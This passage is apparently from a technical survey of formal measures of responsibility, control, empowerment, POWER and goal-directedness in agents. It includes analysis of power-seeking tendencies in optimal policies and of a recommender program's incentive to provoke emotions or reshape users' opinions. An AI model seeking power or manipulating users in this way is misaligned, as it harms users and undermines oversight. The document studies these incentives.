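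Someone who knows the full mechanism can calculate whether the outcome would have been different. In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) studied whether one driver's decisions affected another's, which nobody can safely test by experimenting on a public road. They reran recorded scenes in a simulator with a driver's decision changed. Across 3,396 scenes, this method identified the links between drivers significantly better than methods that used only observations. But its results depend on the simulator's assumptions about how drivers choose and pursue a target speed.

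### When several acts would have been enough

Suppose a committee of 11 elects a chair by 11 votes to 0. No member's vote made a difference, since the result would have been the same without it. Yet it seems odd to conclude that nobody was responsible for the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. At 11–0, five other members would have to switch sides before one more vote could reverse the result. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. At 6–5, no other changes are needed, so each of the six majority voters has a degree of 1 and each of the five minority voters has 0. (These figures describe a completed vote, and a voter's power beforehand needs a different calculation.)

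The degrees don't have to add up to 1. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) discuss a siege in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who had aimed a gun at the police. Each shot was enough to kill him, so each marksman has a degree of 1/3. The barrister's own act has a degree of 1, because in their model none of the marksmen would have fired without it. Lagnado and colleagues report that people judging such cases also don't divide a fixed amount of responsibility among those involved.

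The number of changes depends on which variables the model contains. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone gets there first. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, Chockler and Halpern's definition gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If we add variables for which stone hits, Suzy gets 1 and Billy gets 0. Suzy gets 1 because the definition lets us suppose that she doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw still misses. If we rule out that scenario as unreasonable, her degree goes back to 1/2.

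Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object to holding only Suzy responsible. They argue that if two assassins shot someone at the same moment, we would blame both, whichever bullet arrived first.

A similar problem affects the unreliable lever. When it isn't working and the coin lights the lamp, the lever has no effect even if it is up. But if "working" is a variable we may change, a single change makes the lamp depend on the lever, so the lever gets a degree of 1/2. If "working" is a fixed background cause, the lever gets 0.

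### The choice of baseline

An agent with a two-position lever has only one alternative to what it did. When an agent has more than two possible actions, someone has to choose which alternative to compare with the actual action. This alternative is called the baseline. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, faced this choice when they built a neural network to mark which changes on a screen a game-playing program had controlled.

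They rejected two simple baselines. The first compares what the agent did with every other action it could have taken, and counts a change as controlled if any of those actions would have altered it. A player standing still beside a box would then control the box's failure to move, because the player could have pushed it. Almost everything nearby would likewise count as controlled all the time.

The other baseline is doing nothing. Suppose a bomb is about to explode, and the player will lose health by staying put or moving left, but not by moving right. Staying put is the same as the baseline, so measured against it, that choice causes none of the damage, even though the player could easily have escaped.

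Corcoll and colleagues instead subtract the average change over all available actions from the change that actually followed. They base this on evidence that people judge causes by comparing what happened with what normally happens. For instance, people blame a forest fire on lightning and not on oxygen, because oxygen is always there. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of causation that similarly takes normality into account.

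The average doesn't quite give the result that Corcoll and colleagues describe for the bomb. They treat no change in health as normal, so moving right gets no credit for avoiding the damage. But if left, right and staying put are the only actions and all count equally, the average loss is two thirds of the damage. Staying put is then responsible for only the remaining third, and moving right gets credit for preventing two thirds.

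The result also depends on how many actions produce the same outcome. On the panel where one button in 100 lights the lamp, pressing that button has a controlled effect of 0.99. If 99 of the buttons lit the lamp, pressing any one of them would have an effect of only 0.01.

The network learned from 500,000 examples of random play. One part receives only the screen and predicts what normally happens next. The other also receives the action and predicts the rest, which counts as the controlled effect. Corcoll and colleagues compared the network with a program that tries to identify controlled regions by predicting which action the player took. They tested how well the pixels marked by each method could be used to predict changes in particular objects, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions.

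| Object | Corcoll and colleagues' network | Action-guessing program |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes the player pushes | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Lights switched on from a distance | 0.93 | 0.41 |

The action-guessing program named the right action about 88% of the time. Corcoll and colleagues suggest that such programs can still miss the boxes because seeing where the player moved is enough to guess the action.

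They call their measure of normality "far from ideal", because what people consider normal depends on the context. Another limit is that such a network learns average changes from play, so it would mark the lamp as uncontrolled with both the disconnected lever and the scrambled one, unless its input included the coin.

### Responsibility afterwards and control beforehand

One can object that counterfactual dependence measures responsibility after the event, whereas an agent has control before acting. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) makes this distinction for computer systems. Forward-looking notions describe the power of agents and events to affect outcomes in general, while backward-looking ones help engineers find out what went wrong in a particular run. A person who can't see the scrambled lever's coin has no control, yet her PN is 1.

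Baier and colleagues give an example in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails, and the outcome of interest is a mismatch. If a mismatch occurs, either player would have prevented it by choosing the other side, but neither could have guaranteed a match beforehand.

Calculating responsibility in advance doesn't remove the difficulty. Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent considers possible before acting. They imagine ten marksmen who shoot at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

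If someone can't see the scrambled lever's coin, putting the lever up and putting it down each have a degree of blame of 0.5 for the lamp being on, so these figures don't help her choose. With the unreliable lever at q = 0.5, the degrees of blame are 0.5 for "up" and 0 for "down". For both levers, the difference between the two figures is the average effect, which an experiment can measure without any counterfactuals.

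A better reply to the objection considers what the agent knew. Baier and colleagues call a player strategically responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the game, the player knew enough to ensure it would not happen. Neither player in the secret game meets this condition. But in another version, a coin toss replaces one player's choice, and the other player sees the result before choosing. If that player still produces a mismatch, he is strategically responsible for it. He is in the same position as someone who can see the scrambled lever's coin.

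Baier and colleagues prove that this kind of responsibility is closely tied to control. A group can rule out an outcome in advance exactly when, in every possible game that ends with the outcome, there was a point at which the group knew enough to rule it out. (The members pool their knowledge and forget nothing.)

Their result is all-or-nothing, but forward and backward responsibility can also be related by degrees. In *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021), a paper on climate action, forward responsibility at a decision point often equals the maximum backward responsibility that any action there could produce. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) proposes as an axiom that forward responsibility never exceeds this maximum. Effective empowerment likewise never exceeds empowerment.

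Lagnado and colleagues find that people's judgments of responsibility depend both on whether someone made a difference to the outcome and on how important that person seemed before anyone acted.

Tian and Pearl use the probability of sufficiency to guide decisions. Mr B has survived without the drug that killed Mr A and is thinking of starting it. His risk is the probability of sufficiency. Combined data from the trial and from people who chose for themselves place it between 0.2% and 3.1%, or at 0.2% if the drug never prevents a death. The death rates among people who took the drug, 0.2% for those who chose it and 1.6% for those given it in the trial, don't measure his risk. Surviving without the drug is evidence about how he would respond to it, and neither study tested the drug on people selected for having survived without it.

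This use of a counterfactual assumes that the hidden causes stay the same between the observation and the action. Tian and Pearl consider that reasonable for machines and for a patient's genes, but less so for economies, where conditions change quickly. With the scrambled lever, if the coin stays as it landed, a person who finds the lamp off with the lever down can put the lever up and be certain of light. If someone tosses the coin again before she moves the lever, her chance of light goes back to 50%.

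## Control as the ability to reach goals

Empowerment does not depend on what the agent wants. An eight-level brightness dial gives its owner 3 bits of empowerment, even if they only care whether the lamp is on. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. A device that could rearrange the dust in a million ways but never remove it would give its owner about 20 bits of empowerment, though it could not clean the room. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals, which they consider a key part of power.

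### Value of control

With a single known goal, we can ask how much an agent would gain by controlling a particular variable. An influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks which variables the agent decides and which measure its success, or utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define two concepts. A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could expect more utility by choosing the rule that sets X as well as its own policy:

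max E[U] over policies π < max E[U] over policies π and rules g for X.

Suppose green grass is worth 1 to Mr Jones and running the sprinkler costs 0.2. He waters on the 70% of days that are dry, so his expected utility is 0.86. If he could make it rain every day, his expected utility would be 1. Rain therefore has value of control for him, even though he cannot affect the weather.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive only on a variable it can affect. It has one if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would differ if the variable took the value that some other decision would have given it, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. Mr Jones has an instrumental control incentive on the grass on a dry day, because leaving the sprinkler off would have turned the grass brown, and he would be worse off with brown grass. He has none on a rainy day, when the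 grass is green anyway, and he never has one on the rain, because he can't affect it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows where each of these is possible. An instrumental control incentive requires a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. Value of control requires only a path from X to the utility, after one deletes the arrows from observations that can't help the agent decide.

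Their example is a program that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. It could gain from controlling the user's original opinions, but it can affect only the clicks and the user's opinions after reading. If strong emotions make clicks easier to predict, the program has an incentive to provoke them. Rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences would remove this incentive.

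The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is. In *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure a related quantity they call influence power. It is the best chance of success the agent can get by setting a variable, minus the average chance if the agent leaves that variable alone. Both chances assume the agent makes the best choices available afterwards.

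A variable's influence power can differ greatly from its average effect on the outcome. In one example, a variable has an average effect of 0.64 but an influence power of 0, because the agent can set a later variable that overrides it. In another, half of all patients carry an allergy gene. A drug cures everyone without the gene and nobody with it. Without the drug, 40% of patients recover. A skin test for the gene doesn't itself affect recovery, so its average effect is 0. But it detects 90% of carriers, which lets the doctor withhold the drug from them. If every patient has the test, 68% recover, compared with 51.8% if only a random tenth have it. The test's influence power is the difference, 0.162.

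Influence power can also be negative. Suppose an indicator shows how the scrambled lever's hidden coin landed. Someone who reads it can always turn the lamp on, but if they jam the indicator in one position, they succeed only half the time. The indicator's influence power is therefore −0.5. Value of control can't be negative, because the agent can always choose a rule that leaves the variable as it was.

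### POWER: an average over many rewards

An agent's control over a situation shouldn't depend on one goal that it happens to have. Philosophers who take the dispositional view define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner, Smith and colleagues make this precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They represent each goal as a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state, and average over a probability distribution of such functions:

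POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)].

V*_R(s) is the largest total reward an agent can expect when it starts in state s, with the reward at each step counting γ times as much as at the step before. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose the rewards of different states are independent, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent in a dead end receives the same reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the mean reward. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two random rewards. With n such states, POWER is n/(n + 1). A two-position switch therefore has a POWER of 0.67, and the eight-level dial has 0.89. Between the switch and the dial, empowerment triples from 1 bit to 3, but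 POWER rises by only 0.22, because the best of eight random rewards is not much better than the best of two.

The agent's patience can also affect its POWER. Suppose it can stay where it is or visit a second state, but must return immediately after each visit. Its POWER is close to 2/3 if it cares only about the next step, and approaches 7/12 as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because it can spend at most half its time in the second state.

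With the unreliable lever, an agent gets the lamp state it prefers with probability (1 + q)/2, where q is the lever's average effect. This gives a POWER of 1/2 + q/6, which rises linearly with q. Empowerment is much less sensitive to q when q is small. It is 0.007 bits at q = 0.1 and 0.19 bits at q = 0.5.

These values change with the distribution of rewards. As Turner and colleagues note, if the only possible reward is for being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. If everyone wants the lamp on, a lamp that is stuck on has a POWER of 1, the same as one with a working switch. An unreliable lever at q = 0.5 has a POWER of only 0.75. With a distribution this narrow, POWER measures how well the situation suits people, whether or not they can control it.

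They address this by comparing states under many distributions. If we swap the rewards for "on" and "off", the stuck lamp's POWER falls to 0, while the working switch's stays at 1. They prove that when one state's options include a copy of another's, the state with more options has at least as much POWER under most distributions. This lets us rank some pairs of states, but calculating any one state's POWER still requires choosing a distribution.

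POWER also assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy for each reward. The 2019 paper's theorems describe which actions such agents tend to choose, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to a wide range of agents that don't act optimally. Measuring what a fallible person could achieve requires a model of how that person behaves.

### Capability and individual power

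Heitzig and Potham include such a model. They want an AI system that increases people's power without guessing their actual goals, so they need to measure how well a person could reach any of a wide range of goals. A goal g is a set of states in which the person would consider it attained. The person's capability for g in state s is

- 1 if s is in g
- 0 if s is a final state outside g
- γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise, where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1.

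In this expectation, the person pursues g in their usual way, mistakes included, while everyone else behaves as the model predicts. Capability is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. Suppose someone wants to turn on the lamp with the unreliable lever. With q = 0.5, each try succeeds with probability 0.75, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With one try, their capability is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. With two, it is 0.9 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.675), or about 0.83.

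Six axioms support this recursion. Capability must depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events, be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and equal 1 only once the person has attained the goal. Before then, it must depend only on the possible capabilities at the next step and their probabilities, and rise continuously with them. Finally, a possible outcome that two situations share must not affect which of them gives more capability. These axioms still allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

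Individual power combines the person's capabilities for all the goals in a chosen family:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

Here the axioms determine almost everything:

1. Individual power doesn't depend on which goals the person can reach, only on how reachable they are. It rises with each capability and doesn't change if someone adds an unreachable goal. In comparing two situations, a goal that is equally reachable in both makes no difference. It must therefore be based on a sum of some function of the capabilities.
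2. Moving capability from a less reachable goal to a more reachable one increases power, so the function must curve upwards.
3. A delay that discounts all capabilities equally doesn't change which situation ranks higher. Only a power function, C^ζ with ζ above 1, meets this condition as well.
4. If two situations are unconnected, their individual powers add up. The chance of reaching a goal in both is the product of the separate chances, and the logarithm turns products into sums.

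A person who can reach any of k goals for certain has an individual power of log₂ k bits, the same as the empowerment of an agent with k distinguishable outcomes. The eight-level dial therefore gives 1 bit, the same as a switch, to someone who only cares whether the lamp is on or off. It gives 3 bits only if each brightness level is a separate goal.

### The exponent

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability counts. With ζ = 1, four goals that a person would each reach half the time give 1 bit, the same as two goals they would always reach. With ζ = 2, the four unreliable goals give 0 bits, while the two certain ones still give 1.

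Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, partly because of a symmetry. If k outcomes each occur with probability 1/k whatever the person does, individual power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They interpret this case as chance having all the power, so they want its value to be as far below 0 as the value for complete control is above 0. Complete control over k outcomes gives log₂ k, so ζ must be 2.

| System | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Individual power, ζ = 1 (bits) | Individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
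|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary switch | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreliable lever, q = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Unreliable lever, q = 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| Scrambled lever, coin hidden | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| Scrambled lever, coin visible | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp stuck on | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

This table assumes a single undiscounted trial, a person who makes no mistakes, and rewards and goals that concern only the lamp. The negative values occur because the table leaves out whether the lamp is already in the desired state. In the full framework, each state has at least one goal that counts as attained, so individual power can't fall below 0.

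The last column shows a drawback of ζ = 2. At q = 0.4, each lamp state is reachable with probability 0.7, so individual power is −0.03 bits. This is slightly less than for a lamp that is stuck on, even though the unreliable lever gives its user some control and the stuck lamp gives none. With a larger exponent, individual power measures how predictable the outcome is as well as how far the person can choose it. Setting ζ = 1 avoids this problem here but breaks the second axiom.

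### Habits and mistakes

Individual power gives better results than empowerment in two earlier cases. Mr Jones has an effective empowerment of 0, but on a dry day he could make the grass green or let it turn brown, which gives him an individual power of 1 bit. He has this power even though he never wants brown grass. On a rainy day, the grass can only be green, so his individual power is 0.

The other case is the stranger at the panel of 100 buttons, whose empowerment is 1 bit whether or not she knows which button turns on the lamp. If she presses a button at random, she has a 1% chance of turning the lamp on when she wants it on, and a 99% chance of leaving it off when she wants it off. These capabilities add up to 1, so with ζ = 1 her individual power is 0. Once she knows which button works, her individual power is 1 bit.

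Having more options can even reduce individual power. Heitzig and Potham consider a menu in which each option leads to a different goal, and a person who is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. If the right option is 20 times as likely and ζ = 2, individual power peaks at 2.40 bits with 19 options. With 100 options, it falls to 1.50 bits because the person makes more mistakes, although the menu's empowerment rises from 4.25 to 6.64 bits.

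They prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment when a fully rational person makes one choice, each outcome is a separate goal, and ζ = 1. This can fail for someone who isn't fully informed, such as the stranger at the panel. All such results depend on the model of the person. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper about this approach, warns that flaws in training could produce a convenient but inaccurate world model, leading to a kind of wishful thinking about how people behave.

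### From individual power to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power and empowerment through a third measure, goal revelation. It is the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and the course of events that results, so it measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. If the person would behave identically for every goal, it is 0. It can't exceed log₂ N for N equally likely goals. They prove that

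floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised directed information ≤ empowerment.

The lower bound is calculated from individual power. The realised directed information is measured from the person's actions to the states that follow, under their actual behaviour and averaged over their possible goals. Empowerment here refers to the closed-loop version.

The first inequality imagines an observer who guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal they reached. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. With N equally likely goals, the success rate is at least 2^I/N, so the observer's error rate is at most e = 1 − 2^I/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that an observer who is rarely wrong can't have much uncertainty left. This gives the floor

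B = log₂ N − h₂(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h₂ is the entropy of a biased coin. Once e reaches (N − 1)/N, the error rate of blind guessing, B is 0.

The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Directed information equals goal revelation plus the information from those actions varying in ways the goal doesn't explain. Someone who ignores their goal and sets a working switch by tossing a coin produces 1 bit of directed information and no goal revelation. The two quantities are equal if each goal leads to a fixed way of behaving.

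The third inequality holds because the person's actual behaviour is one of the policies over which empowerment takes its maximum.

The unreliable lever at q = 0.5 shows how close these quantities can be. Let the goals be "on" and "off", and let ζ = 1. The person reaches either goal with probability 0.75, so individual power is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. The observer's error rate is at most 0.25, and the floor is 1 − h₂(0.25), or 0.19 bits. The lever's empowerment is also 0.19 bits, so goal revelation and directed information must be 0.19 bits too. With ζ = 2, the floor drops to 0.01 bits, while goal revelation, directed information and empowerment stay the same.

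The sticky lever, on which "up" always turns the lamp on but "down" turns it off only half the time, separates some of them.

| System, ζ = 1 | Individual power | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable lever, q = 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Sticky lever | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Working switch, moved at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

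The sticky lever has the same individual power as the unreliable lever because its user succeeds with probability 1 for one goal and 0.5 for the other. But when the lamp goes off, an observer can be certain that the user wanted it off, which raises goal revelation above the floor. The lever's empowerment is slightly higher than its goal revelation because the empowerment measure allows the user to move the lever down less than half the time.

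An observer may fail to identify a person's goal because different goals lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours lead to the same events. If a hundred goals produce only two ways of behaving, an observer watching the person can learn at most 1 bit about which goal they have.

### The toggle board and the swapped interface

None of these inequalities holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a person who has three steps to enter a chosen one of four rooms. There is also a board of seven toggle switches unrelated to the rooms. A robot decides whether the rooms or the switches will respond to the person.

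If the robot makes the toggles work and blocks the rooms, the person can flip any of the seven toggles or wait at each step. This allows 8³ = 512 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. But the person can't enter any room, so goal revelation and every capability are 0. If the robot opens the rooms and freezes the toggles, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay outside. These 13 possibilities give only 3.70 bits of empowerment, but every goal is attainable and goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals.

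A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless board. With more toggles or more steps, the board's advantage in empowerment grows without limit. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that empowerment and POWER can be useful measures without being suitable targets for an AI system to maximise.

Goal revelation has a different weakness, which is that it can stay high even when the person never reaches their goal. Suppose an interface offers two goals. It delivers the one the person pursues 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about the goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits and the floor is 0.53 bits. If someone then swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap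 can identify the goal as well as before. But the person's success rate falls from 90% to 0, and the floor also falls to 0.

A real person would probably soon notice the swap and do the opposite of what they used to do, which would return their success rate to 90%. The fall to 0 therefore depends on the person's old habits as well as the interface. Goal revelation still doesn't reflect either change in success rate, because it is 0.9 bits before the swap, after it, and after the person has adapted.

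### Fifty thousand random states

The board and the swapped interface are deliberately extreme examples. To compare the measures in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person chose one of eight actions, and each action could lead to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was also a goal. The person always chose the action most likely to achieve the current goal. The exponent was 1.

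The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. Most of the remaining uncertainty about the goal came from the random outcomes. In a third of the states, two or more goals also shared the same best action.

The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. When the top states differed, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

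These simulations also favoured agreement between the measures. Every outcome was a goal, so all of the person's influence could help them reach one, and the person always knew which action was best, so no case resembled the swapped interface. Agreement still declined as the environments grew. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

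### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers a person pursuing a single goal over a fixed number of steps. "Never enter the room" counts as a goal only if it means not entering before the last step. The theorem also assumes that everyone can see the full state of the world. The scrambled lever with a hidden coin fits this assumption only if we average over the coin, which makes the lever equivalent to a disconnected one.

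The floor also requires that all the goals be equally likely and that no course of events satisfy more than one of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can meet the second condition by counting only the first goal the person reaches, but a detour through another goal then counts as a failure. For overlapping goals, they also derive a different floor, which one can estimate from records of a system in use.

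Someone also has to choose the family of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a family that divides some goals into many more variants than others can distort the result. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, which removes the need to choose but again counts outcomes that nobody wants.

The toggle board shows how much the measure depends on this choice. Suppose the toggles are the keys of an instrument, and we add each of the 512 ways of playing it to the family as a separate goal. With ζ = 1, the person's individual power is 9 bits when the robot makes the keys work. When the robot opens the rooms instead, the person can only enter one of the four rooms or leave the keys untouched, which gives 2.32 bits. Individual power is therefore higher with the working board, as empowerment was.

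## Goal-directedness: whether influence is used for an end

A falling rock can dam a stream or crush a car, but it isn't trying to do either. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a harder case, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, even though its size looks chosen to stop the water. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

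They use this contrast to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Mr Jones is an agent if he would stop watering grass that needs no water, but not if he would keep watering gravel out of habit. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls functional agency on this definition, which concerns how a system behaves, not whether it has experiences.

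Whether a system is an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. If someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way. The finished program has a fixed policy and usually isn't an agent, but the training process is.

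### Mechanism variables and the mouse

An ordinary causal model of the lawn has one variable for the sprinkler and one for the grass. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. The grass's mechanism variable describes how the grass responds to water, and the sprinkler's is Mr Jones's policy. An arrow from the grass's mechanism variable to the sprinkler's means he would water differently if the grass responded differently.

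The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the squares are icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this will choose left. The same happens if the ice makes the mouse slip 75% of the time.

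The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change, so an experimenter would keep the ice or the cheese altered for many trials in a row, until the mouse's behaviour settled. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would not show whether the mouse adapts.

The procedure for finding agents and their goals has four steps:

1. Change one variable while holding all the others fixed except a second one. If the second responds, draw an arrow to it from the first. Do this for every pair, including the mechanism variables.
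2. For each arrow between two mechanism variables, take the ordinary variable that belongs to the first and cut its effects on everything that follows. Keep the arrow as a candidate only if the second mechanism still responds to the first.
3. Now cut the effects of the ordinary variable that belongs to the second mechanism. Keep the arrow only if the response stops, which means that the second mechanism was responding because of what its variable brings about.
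4. Each remaining arrow runs from the mechanism of a goal to the mechanism of a decision.

The mouse's policy responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the ice. Its position is therefore only a means, and step 2 removes the arrow for the ice. Getting the cheese has no further effects, so the arrow for the cheese passes step 2. It also passes step 3, because the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location if its choices no longer affected where it went. The procedure correctly identifies the direction of movement as the decision and getting the cheese as the goal.

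Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and don't switch arbitrarily between equally good policies. The procedure can fail when the assumptions don't hold. For example, it labels a person and a robot as a single agent if they share one goal.

*Agent Incentives* argues that rewarding a recommendation program for predicted clicks removes its incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues also use mechanism variables to find a gap in this argument, which they say depends on where the predictions come from. If developers train the prediction model on past users' clicks, its predictions will reflect how recommendations changed those users' opinions. The program's policy will then adapt to how people are influenced, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is influencing them in a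 goal-directed way.

### Agent or device?

The adaptation test gives only a yes or no. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree, based on Dennett's idea that we can describe a system either by its mechanism or by its goals, whichever works better. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a goal of reaching the ground does, because only the laws explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves without searching ahead, is much easier to describe as trying to win at Go than by listing its many numerical weights.

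They turn this into a probability. Before seeing any behaviour, an observer considers the agent and device explanations equally likely. Afterwards,

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation was a rule that determined each move based on the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The agent explanation was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons by the quickest route. Both explanations allowed for errors.

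| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The agent explanation fits the 66-step path better than the device explanation, despite the detours, because that balloon is hard to reach. On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation fits this path better than an agent with a single goal, but an agent that occasionally changes its goal fits far better than either. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers.

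Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is so simple that referring to a goal can't shorten the description of it. And because the comparison uses only what the system actually does, it could misclassify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the predictions of a forecaster who knows the goal with those of one who considers every option equally likely.

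A goal alone doesn't predict how skilfully someone will pursue it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the agent could achieve, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. For a policy π and a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, the measure is

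MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log₂ m(D | what the agent observes) − log₂(1/|D|) ) ].

The maximum is over these most random policies m, the sum is over the agent's decisions D, and |D| is the number of options in a decision. (They use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the result in bits.)

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. There is no ice in this example, and the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single decision, the most random policies choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how closely the mouse pursues the goal. The mouse moves at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best option when β is large.

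| β | Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 2.30 | 0.99 | −0.34 |

The best prediction matches the mouse's real success rate, so the mouse's MEG is 0.28 bits. At β = 2.30 the score is negative because the forecaster gives a move towards the cheese a probability near 1, but the mouse moves away a fifth of the time. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 1 bit.

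MEG is never negative and can't exceed the sum of log₂|D| over all the decisions. It is 0 for an agent that chooses entirely at random, and reaches its maximum if the agent follows the only optimal policy. Adding a constant to the utilities or multiplying them by a nonzero constant doesn't change it. The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

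They also prove that an agent has a MEG of 0 for any goal it can't influence. If nothing the agent does affects the goal, every policy is equally successful, and the most random of these policies is to choose all options equally often, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict what the agent will do. Someone who always pushes a disconnected lever up, hoping to turn on the lamp, has a MEG of 0 for that goal.

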